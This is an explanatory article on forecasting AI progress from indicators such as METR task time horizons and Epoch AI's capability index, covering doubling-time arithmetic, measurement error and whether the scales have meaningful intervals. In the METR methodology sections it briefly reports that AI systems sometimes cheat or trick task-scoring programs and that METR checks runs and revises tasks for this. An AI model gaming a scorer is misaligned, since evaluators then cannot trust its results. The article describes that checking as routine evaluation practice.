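# Forecasting AI progress when capability indicators disagree

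## What is being forecast, and the indicators used

Forecasting AI progress means estimating when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. That event is the target of the forecast. Forecasters extrapolate from indicators, which include expert opinion and quantities they can measure now, such as test scores, the length of the tasks that AI completes, computing power and sales. Different indicators often imply different dates for the same target, and forecasters have to work out which of these conflicts are real.

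The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes for each AI model from its results on dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests. The first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, came out in September 2024. Since then the best ECI score has risen in nearly a straight line, by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's fit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, plots the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. That curve has become steeper over time, though the two indicators cover largely the same models.

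Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scores 150 on the ECI, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, scores 155. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons on METR's tasks of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6. The same step is therefore an unremarkable five points on the ECI but about seven hours on METR's measure, which is more than Opus 4.5's entire time horizon.

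Most of the contrast comes from the vertical axis. On an ordinary axis, the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eleven to twelve. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight to sixteen, and anything that doubles at a steady pace appears as a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of METR's horizons for this reason, and the curve becomes two fairly straight segments, the steeper one beginning with the reasoning models. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one about every four months, which is close to the recent pace on METR's own chart. A five-point step may not mean the same gain in ability everywhere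 on the scale, and some critics argue that no measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals.

### From an indicator to a date

An extrapolation needs three numbers: the indicator's current value, its rate of growth, and a threshold, meaning the value at which the forecaster will count the target as reached. If the indicator grows exponentially, the handiest way to state the rate is a doubling time, and the date follows:

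date = now + doubling time × log2(threshold / current value)

The last term is the number of doublings. For example, log2(8) is 3 because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster in March 2026 takes Cotra's twelve hours as the current value and sets the threshold at a task of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. The threshold is 167 times the current value, which is 7.4 doublings away. At four months per doubling, it would be reached in 29.5 months, in August 2028. At seven months per doubling, which is near the average pace from 2019 to 2025, it would be reached in mid-2030. For an index that rises in a straight line, the wait is the distance to the threshold divided by the points gained per year.

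Both calculations assume that growth continues at its present pace, which forecasters dispute. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, count this assumption among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasts from time horizons. They write that people disagree strongly about how much faster than exponentially the horizon will grow as developers put more computing power and better algorithms into training, and that predictions differ vastly as a result.

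Because the inputs are uncertain, a careful forecast is a probability distribution rather than a single date. The distribution divides 100% of the probability among all possible outcomes. A quantile is the value below which a given share of that probability lies, and the median is the 50% quantile. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20% quantile was about 15 hours and her 80% quantile was about 40, so she gave a 20% chance to a figure below about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above about 40. The median is about 1.6 times the 20% quantile, and the 80% quantile is about 1.67 times the median. These ratios are nearly equal, so the forecast is almost symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, which is natural for a quantity that grows by multiplication. Distributions over dates work the same way,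 except that some of the probability may be assigned to the event never happening.

### Five families of indicator

Benchmarks usually report the percentage of problems that a model solves. No score can pass 100%, so a single benchmark eventually stops separating the best models, which researchers call saturation. Indices such as the ECI avoid this by combining many tests into one scale. Epoch AI started with nearly 40 tests and set the arbitrary unit by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, puts the best current score at 174. If the best score rises 14 points a year, it will reach 200 in about 22 months. This is only a forecast of a score, and we can learn something about the world from it only if someone can argue for what a model scoring 200 would be able to do.

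Time horizons are measured in a more tangible unit, hours of human work. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR timed skilled people on most of a set of over a hundred software tasks, ran AI systems on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating an AI's chance of success to the time a human needs. A twelve-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI can run unattended. The date formula applies directly once the forecaster has chosen a threshold and a success rate of 50% or 80%.

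Computing power, or compute, is an input to AI, not a result. Analysts such as Epoch AI estimate the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model. Globaia puts the growth at five-fold a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Forecasting a date from this trend requires a theory of how much compute the target needs. The AI Futures Project's model takes this approach. It uses effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and relies on other indicators to set the amount a milestone will need.

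Revenue and use are evidence of what people find AI good for. Companies and the press report revenue in dollars, often as an annualised figure, which scales the current rate of sales up to a full year. Epoch AI estimates that the combined figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $30.4 billion a year later, a factor of 4.8, or one doubling every 5.3 months. Coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, is a related indicator. Lifland and his co-authors prefer it to revenue and time horizons for forecasting a date. They extrapolate the uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means no help, so a move from 1.5 to 2 is one full doubling. Their threshold is the uplift they expect when the target is reached.

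Expert judgement comes from surveys of researchers, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. These forecasts are already expressed as a year or a probability, so the analyst does not have to choose a threshold. Each respondent has privately converted the evidence into a forecast, which makes the reasoning hard to check.

### Why the target comes first

A threshold is meaningful only if the forecaster says what it is a threshold for. Four milestones recur in the debate, and they are far apart.

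The term "high-level machine intelligence" comes from surveys of experts. It means that unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", in the wording that Epoch AI quotes, and it seems to include physical work by robots. Full automation of labour, a milestone from the same line of surveys, means that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. However, the survey question is about feasibility, not adoption by employers.

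The AI Futures Project defined two narrower milestones. Automated Coder is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Superhuman AI researcher is reached when a company would rather have automated researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Because both definitions depend on a hypothetical choice, the milestones can arrive without any company dismissing staff, and human engineers may still be of some use when they do. However, outsiders will struggle to establish the dates, since the evidence is a preference inside a company.

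Forecasts of different targets can give different dates without conflicting. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder had moved to mid-2028, while Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of researchers whose median for high-level machine intelligence was 2047. One person could hold both views, for instance by thinking that software work is much easier to automate than physical work such as plumbing. But machines that beat people at every task also beat them at coding, so in any consistent set of forecasts, the probability of high-level machine intelligence by a given year cannot exceed the probability of Automated Coder by that year.

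Forecasts of similar targets can still disagree considerably. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Apart from robots, this target is close to high-level machine intelligence, so definitions alone can hardly explain the gap between this forecast and 2047. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Forecasts can also differ because they assume different conditions. The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a forecaster who expects governments or companies to slow AI down could accept it and still name a later date.

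### Four sources of disagreement

Forecast dates can differ even when one group is forecasting a single target. For the superhuman AI researcher, the simple extrapolations in the November update range from July 2027 to mid-2028, depending on whether they extend the trend in AI's skill at choosing research directions, in the speed-up that staff report, or in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs. Gaps between forecasts have four possible sources, each of which calls for a different response: different targets, different thresholds, measurement error, and real differences in what is improving.

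A forecast date can change because the threshold changed, even when the data didn't. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his threshold for Automated Coder, the 80% time horizon he thought it would need, from three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Dividing the threshold by three removes log2(3), or about 1.6, doublings from the date formula. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that brings the date forward by a little over six months. Measuring time horizons more precisely would not show which threshold was right. By August Lifland and his co-authors doubted that any finite time horizon corresponds to Automated Coder.

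Measurement error is easier to quantify. Cotra notes that the twelve-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks that long. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or nearly 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. Human working times are also noisy, and METR (2026) estimates that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. A 30% reduction is half a doubling, or two months of progress at the same rate.

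*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A factor of 2.3 moves the forecast date by about five months, however distant the threshold is. An error in the doubling time moves the date further for more distant thresholds, because it applies to every doubling still to come. A 10% longer doubling time adds three months to a 30-month wait and six months to a 60-month wait.

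Sometimes the indicators differ because AI is improving faster at some things than at others. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. It saw no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML V2, where models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The contrast is sharper in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that when models had to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are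 Wrong*, similarly argues that time horizons inferred from benchmarks far exceed those in AI companies' internal work.

Better statistics will not reconcile indicators that measure different abilities, so the forecaster has to ask which of those abilities the target depends on. For example, a superhuman AI researcher presumably needs good judgement about which experiments are worth running, but an Automated Coder might not.

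The forecaster therefore starts by defining the target clearly enough that someone could later decide whether it had happened. Next, the forecaster checks what each indicator measures, in what unit and with how much error, and varies the metric, the data and the curve to see how far the date moves. It makes sense to combine the results into one distribution only after these steps, since an earlier average may mix answers to different questions. Finally, the forecaster writes the forecast down and compares it with events. Cotra did so within two months of her January forecast, and found her figures for software engineering much too conservative.

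## Reading task time horizons

Each step in METR's method involves choices, and many of them affect the horizons much more than the doubling time.

### From test runs to a doubling time

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026. The tasks fall into 79 families of similar tasks and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result, and none requires knowledge of an existing project.

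METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and times them, typically collecting about four attempts per task. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for only the successful attempts. For example, successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would make the tasks about 25% longer. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times and uses an expert's estimate instead.

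The AI then gets the same instructions. METR runs it six times on each task, and every run either passes or fails. Staff check suspicious runs in case the AI tricked the scoring program.

METR assumes that the chance of success falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as the logarithm of the task's length rises. We can write the curve as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. Turning it round gives the length at which the AI succeeds with any probability p:

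horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the term in the first bracket is 1/4.

Suppose an AI passes 80% of its runs on 15-minute tasks and a third of its runs on 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success, meaning passes divided by failures, are 4 on the short tasks and 1/2 on the long ones. The long tasks are 64 times as long, and the odds on them are 8 times lower. Since 8 equals 64 to the power of 0.5, β is 0.5. At the 50% horizon the odds are 1, a quarter of what they are at 15 minutes. With β at 0.5, the odds fall to a quarter when tasks are 16 times as long, so the 50% horizon is four hours. The 80% horizon is 15 minutes, but if β were 1, an AI with the same four-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of one hour.

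METR fits the curve to more than 200 tasks by choosing the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving each task less weight if it belongs to a large family. For Claude Opus 4.6, the fit gives a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and a little over one hour at 80%. Because h and β determine the whole curve, the two horizons are not independent, and better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon.

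To find the margin of error, METR resamples the task families, tasks and runs many times and repeats the fit each time. The 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the results. Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons. The method therefore does not force the growth to be exponential.

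### How the growth estimate has changed

METR's original paper of March 2025 reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or an AI could cheat. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The doubling times came out as follows, with 95% intervals where METR gives them for both versions:

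| Models released | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures since 2019 agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models. For models since 2023, the new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth, although the old and new versions covered largely the same models. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

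The doubling time depends more on the trend line's starting date than on the version of Time Horizon used. In Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time is more than six months if the line begins in 2019 and about three months if it begins in 2024. Forecasters who quote a doubling time should therefore say which years it covers.

METR published its next major update in November 2026, with tasks much longer than any in the earlier versions. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new doubling time is roughly 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. Horizons grow tenfold in a year at that rate, compared with 3.3-fold at seven months per doubling.

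The figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between the two recent figures for Time Horizon 1.1. This suggests that the fast pace of 2024 and 2025 has continued, but doesn't show that it has increased again, so the sequence from seven months to 3.6 shouldn't be read as steady acceleration. The work-week figure also needs caution, since human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. In the update's title, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" as well as improving rapidly.

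### Why the newest horizons are the least certain

The best model's horizon usually attracts the most attention, but it is the one METR can measure least well. The table shows METR's January 2026 estimates for four models and its later estimate for Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.0 hours | 0.5–1.8 hours | 1.8 |
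| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 5.5 |

The January figures for the newer models are probably a little high. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had made all its curves too shallow, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

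To estimate a time horizon well, METR needs some tasks that the AI usually passes and some that it usually fails. METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and the suite had nothing longer than 30 hours. The results could rule out a horizon of two hours but could hardly rule out one of 60 hours. In February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

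Because so few long tasks fix the far end of the curve, very short tasks have a surprisingly large effect on the estimated time horizon. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even occasional failures on them flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

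Other reasonable choices move the estimate by similar amounts. When METR tried several alternative curves, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Excluding the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut the 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a handful of AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR regards the scores as legitimate. For most other models, excluding the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5–10%.

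The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times. METR calculates that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Overestimated tasks are more likely to be among the longest, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels, and the best models' horizons are probably too high. When METR corrected for noise in the time estimates and used only private tasks, its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes. This is less than half the headline figure and at the very bottom of the published interval, but METR considers the correction very uncertain.

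### Two reanalyses

In METR's formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 26 AIs. They used item response theory, a statistical model that estimates test-takers' ability and tests' difficulty together from the scores, and fitted a flexible curve relating a task's difficulty for AI to its human time. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

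To check that the bend was real, they predicted results for task families held back from the fit. Their model was more accurate than the straight-line version on all twelve measures they used. The improvement came mostly from GPT-4-era AIs, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the bend barely changes recent horizons.

It also does little to undermine METR's trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of each AI's ability without converting them into human time, the rescaled points matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of how ability on these tasks has grown than of how many minutes or hours that ability corresponds to. In that respect it resembles an index such as the ECI, which has no natural unit. However, tasks of weeks or months may not continue the straight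 line. Another flat stretch would let horizons rise sharply without much gain in ability, while a steep stretch would keep them from rising much even if ability grew substantially.

METR treats the human task times as exact. The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in them, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. It also accounted for failed human attempts, which suggest that a task is longer than the successful times imply, and this raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR's noise correction lowers the best models' horizons by roughly 30%, so it might nearly cancel the adjustment for failed attempts. Nobody seems to have made both adjustments in one analysis.

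The doubling time barely changed in any of these variations because it depends on the slope of the line on a logarithmic chart. If every task really took 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every point would move up by the same distance and the slope would stay the same.

An error that grows with task length would change the trend's slope. Suppose a trend shows six doublings in 24 months, but METR has overstated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two and measured the short ones correctly. The true rise is then five doublings, and the doubling time is 4.8 months instead of four. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger contractors tended to take on the harder tasks. If they did, they would have finished those tasks faster than typical contractors, and the chart would understate growth. METR acknowledged in its January note that systematic errors in the unmeasured long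 tasks could distort its picture of the acceleration in 2025.

### What a forecaster can take from the chart

The chart supports an estimate of how fast time horizons are growing on self-contained software tasks that a program can score. METR considers this growth rate the most important result, and the reanalyses largely confirm it. Most of the estimates above put the doubling time for recent models at three to five months.

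Even a well-measured slope describes only past growth. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four growth models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The models fitted about equally well, but their predictions for later years differed strongly. METR's original paper found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises faster than an exponential. However, that test covered AI models only up to March 2025.

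The exact level is much less reliable. METR's January note gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, but its author, one of the method's main developers, had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks. Even so, the note says there is little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

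An employer also can't use a time horizon to determine how long a job it can hand to an AI. METR's contractors come to each task without background knowledge, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. An experienced employee who knows the project might finish much sooner. Real work also has vaguer goals and involves other people. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they performed substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

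Many employers also need more than 50% reliability. For the AI in the worked example, with a four-hour horizon and β at 0.5, the formula gives a 98% horizon of six seconds. That figure is unreliable because the curve fits badly at the extremes. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and an AI may be much more reliable on some than on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who can tell these groups apart could safely delegate some long tasks while withholding some short ones.

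Horizons for other kinds of work can be far shorter than for software. In follow-up research, METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes, compared with about two hours for software. Horizons also grew exponentially in several of these other fields, so the growth rate may carry over to new kinds of work better than the horizon length does.

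Very long time horizons are hard to define. In METR's sense, a 1,000-hour task is one that nobody can split into independent pieces, so solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems doesn't qualify. Cotra argues that most human projects lasting months or years consist largely of shorter pieces. If so, AI agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might carry out much larger projects by dividing up the work, and a one-year horizon would add little. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. METR's tasks also involve no interaction with people, so its chart doesn't show whether an AI with a three-year horizon would need regular feedback from a manager.

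METR's staff could use none of the evaluations that AI models designed for the November update, but Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another test of judgement. Newsroom America attributes much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. The method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. METR has too few judgement tasks to predict how quickly models will improve at them, so a forecaster cannot assume that the doubling time for software applies to a target that depends on judgement.

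## Reading composite benchmark indices and converting between scales

METR runs every model on the same suite of tasks, while Epoch AI builds the ECI from whatever tests companies and researchers happened to run. Models from 2023 mostly have scores on tests that would be trivial for current models, and current models have scores on tests where the older ones would get almost nothing right. Epoch AI puts them all on one scale by using models with scores on several tests to link those tests together.

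### How the index joins tests that few models share

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on one equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right, C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b (alpha) sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ (sigma) is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the S-shaped curve that METR also uses. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

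If α is 1, the natural logarithm of a model's ratio of right to wrong answers is the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. For a model that scores 88%, this is ln(88/12), or about 2, so its capability is about two units above the benchmark's difficulty. For one that scores 27%, it is ln(27/73), or about −1, which is one unit below. The models are therefore about three units apart. If α were 6, the same scores would put them only half a unit apart, because a small gain in capability would then raise the score a great deal.

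The same arithmetic can compare models that never took the same test. In a hypothetical example, two benchmarks, Old and New, both have α = 1. Model A scored 50% on Old and 27% on New, so New is one unit harder. Model B took only Old and scored 27%, which puts it one unit below A. Model C took only New and scored 50%, which puts it one unit above A. C is therefore two units above B, so we can predict that B would score about 12% on New.

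Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible combinations were missing. They left out models with three or fewer scores. They then estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The fit did not use release dates, so it did not assume the nearly straight line that appears when one plots the best scores against time.

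The scores don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Predictions stay the same if we add 1 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI chose to set the same two models at 130 and 150, so one unit on the original scale equals about 24 points.

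This is a simplified kind of item response theory. Psychologists normally fit the model to individual questions, but many AI benchmarks lack question-level results, so the ECI treats each benchmark as a single item. Splitting a benchmark into two halves would therefore roughly double its influence.

Scores near the top or bottom of a test carry little information. On the logistic curve, going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to 67%, so a few faulty questions can matter a lot. Every new result also changes the whole fit slightly, and Epoch AI warns that a model's score may shift even when its own data have not changed. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, while *The Epoch Brief* for late October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists it at 166. Two points are nearly two months of progress at the recent pace,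 so a forecaster should take all the scores for a trend from a single data release.

### From index points to hours of work

Nobody has an intuition for a capability of 2.65. Ho and colleagues therefore looked for a more familiar unit and tried METR's time horizons. They used about 60% of the models that had both measures to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, and kept the rest to check it. The result was

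horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

where exp(x) means e to the power of x. The fit had an R² of 0.85, on a measure where 1 is perfect prediction. Single benchmarks mostly did worse. GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test, reached 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

The best capability score to date rose by 0.55 units a year. If we start from 1.60, the score of the original GPT-4, three years at that pace look like this:

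| Year | Capability | Gain | Time horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | – | 4 minutes | – |
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.55 | 29 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 0.55 | 3.6 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.55 | 28 hours | 24 hours |

Capability rises by the same amount each year, while the horizon grows by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, doubling every 4.1 months. Linear growth in capability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon because adding a fixed amount to an exponent multiplies the result by a fixed factor.

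METR's formula already contains this relationship. We can rewrite it as σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), which is the index's equation with the logarithm of the horizon, h, in place of capability and the logarithm of the human time, t, in place of difficulty. On Epoch AI's current scale, the conversion implies that the horizon doubles about every 4.5 points, close to Epoch AI's rule of thumb of five.

Converting to hours also magnifies errors. Ho and colleagues extended their trend by three years to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which they converted to a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their 95% interval for the yearly gain was 0.45 to 0.67 units, so projections from its two ends differ by 0.66 units after three years. That difference multiplies the horizon by 11.4, almost exactly the ratio of 30 weeks to 2.6. The published horizon interval therefore seems to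 reflect only the uncertainty in the slope and to leave out any error in the conversion formula, which Ho and colleagues fitted to horizons of minutes and hours and then applied to months.

### The case against meaningful intervals

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A scale on which equal differences represent equal amounts, such as Celsius, is called an interval scale. According to an argument published in August 2026, no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale.

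The distances between models depend partly on the assumed curve. When α is 1, the logistic curve counts a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 73% to 88% as one unit each, but nothing in the test results shows that these are equal gains in capability. Other S-shaped curves, such as ones with thinner tails or a lopsided middle, can fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. If we assume only that better models score higher, we can rank the models but can't measure the distances between them. IQ has the same problem, because psychologists choose a bell curve and then spread people along it.

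The choice of curve probably matters most for small gaps, such as the distance between two neighbouring releases. The correlation between ECI scores and the models' rank order is about 0.97, so the ranks alone preserve the broad picture. But rank order would be a very poor measure of speed, because a company could appear to accelerate by releasing the same improvement in ten small steps instead of one.

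The more serious objection is that the tests change along with the models. Benchmark writers want to separate current models, so they aim for tests that the best ones partly pass. Telling better models apart from changed tests then depends on assuming that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Many test mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. This may explain some of the apparent speed-up in 2024, though the evidence is far from conclusive.

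Finally, even a scale that perfectly measures success on benchmark questions may not be proportional to ability at anything else. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the ECI in November 2026, yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks.

Time horizons are measured in hours, which have a true zero and a natural unit, but capability is probably not proportional to the horizon. If it were, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been bigger than all earlier progress in AI put together, which is hard to believe. Taking the logarithm of the horizon avoids that conclusion, but the resulting scale is little more than a test score, since each doubling of the horizon in METR's suite corresponds to about six more percentage points of tasks passed. Human working times may also grow exponentially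 as tasks get harder, in which case the exponential trend in horizons would reflect how those times grow as much as how AI improves.

### Which claims survive

We can test a claim by changing the scale in any way that keeps the models in the same order and checking whether the claim is still true. The table shows three hypothetical models, released a year apart, on three scales. We assume the time horizon doubles every five points.

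| Scale | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index points | 130 | 144 | 158 | Steady |
| Time horizon (first model = 1) | 1 | 7 | 49 | Speeding up |
| Score on one benchmark | 50% | 88% | 98% | Slowing down |

The claim that "progress is accelerating" is meaningful only if the speaker names the scale. "Twice as capable" is even less robust, because ratios depend on where the scale's zero is. GPT-5 scores 1.46 times as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original units but only 1.15 times as high on the current scale, entirely because Epoch AI put the zero in a different place.

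As long as the set of benchmarks stays the same, converting between scales doesn't change the order of the models, the date on which one overtook another, or the delay between one reaching a level and another matching it. If one company reaches in December the level that another reached in June, it is six months behind on every scale in the table. It is therefore much safer to compare the dates on which models reached the same level than to compare their levels on a given date.

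A comparison of speeds holds under any relabelling of the scale only when both speeds are measured over the same range of scores. If one company climbs from 150 to 160 in six months and another takes a year, the first is faster however the scale is relabelled. If a single company climbs from 160 to 170 faster than it climbed from 150 to 160, that is weaker evidence that its progress sped up, because points in the upper range may be easier to gain.

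A forecaster who converts both the trend and the threshold to another scale will get the same date, but one who draws a new straight line on that scale may get a very different date. Suppose the threshold in the table's example is an index score of 186. At 14 points a year, the index reaches it two years after Year 2. The equivalent time horizon is 2,401 times the first model's, and the latest yearly gain was 42 times the first model's, so a straight line on that scale takes 56 years to reach the threshold. A straight-line forecast therefore assumes that progress will stay linear on one scale, and the index alone cannot justify that assumption. The best support for it is that progress has been fairly linear on the logarithmic scales for years at a time, but not on the plain horizon scale.

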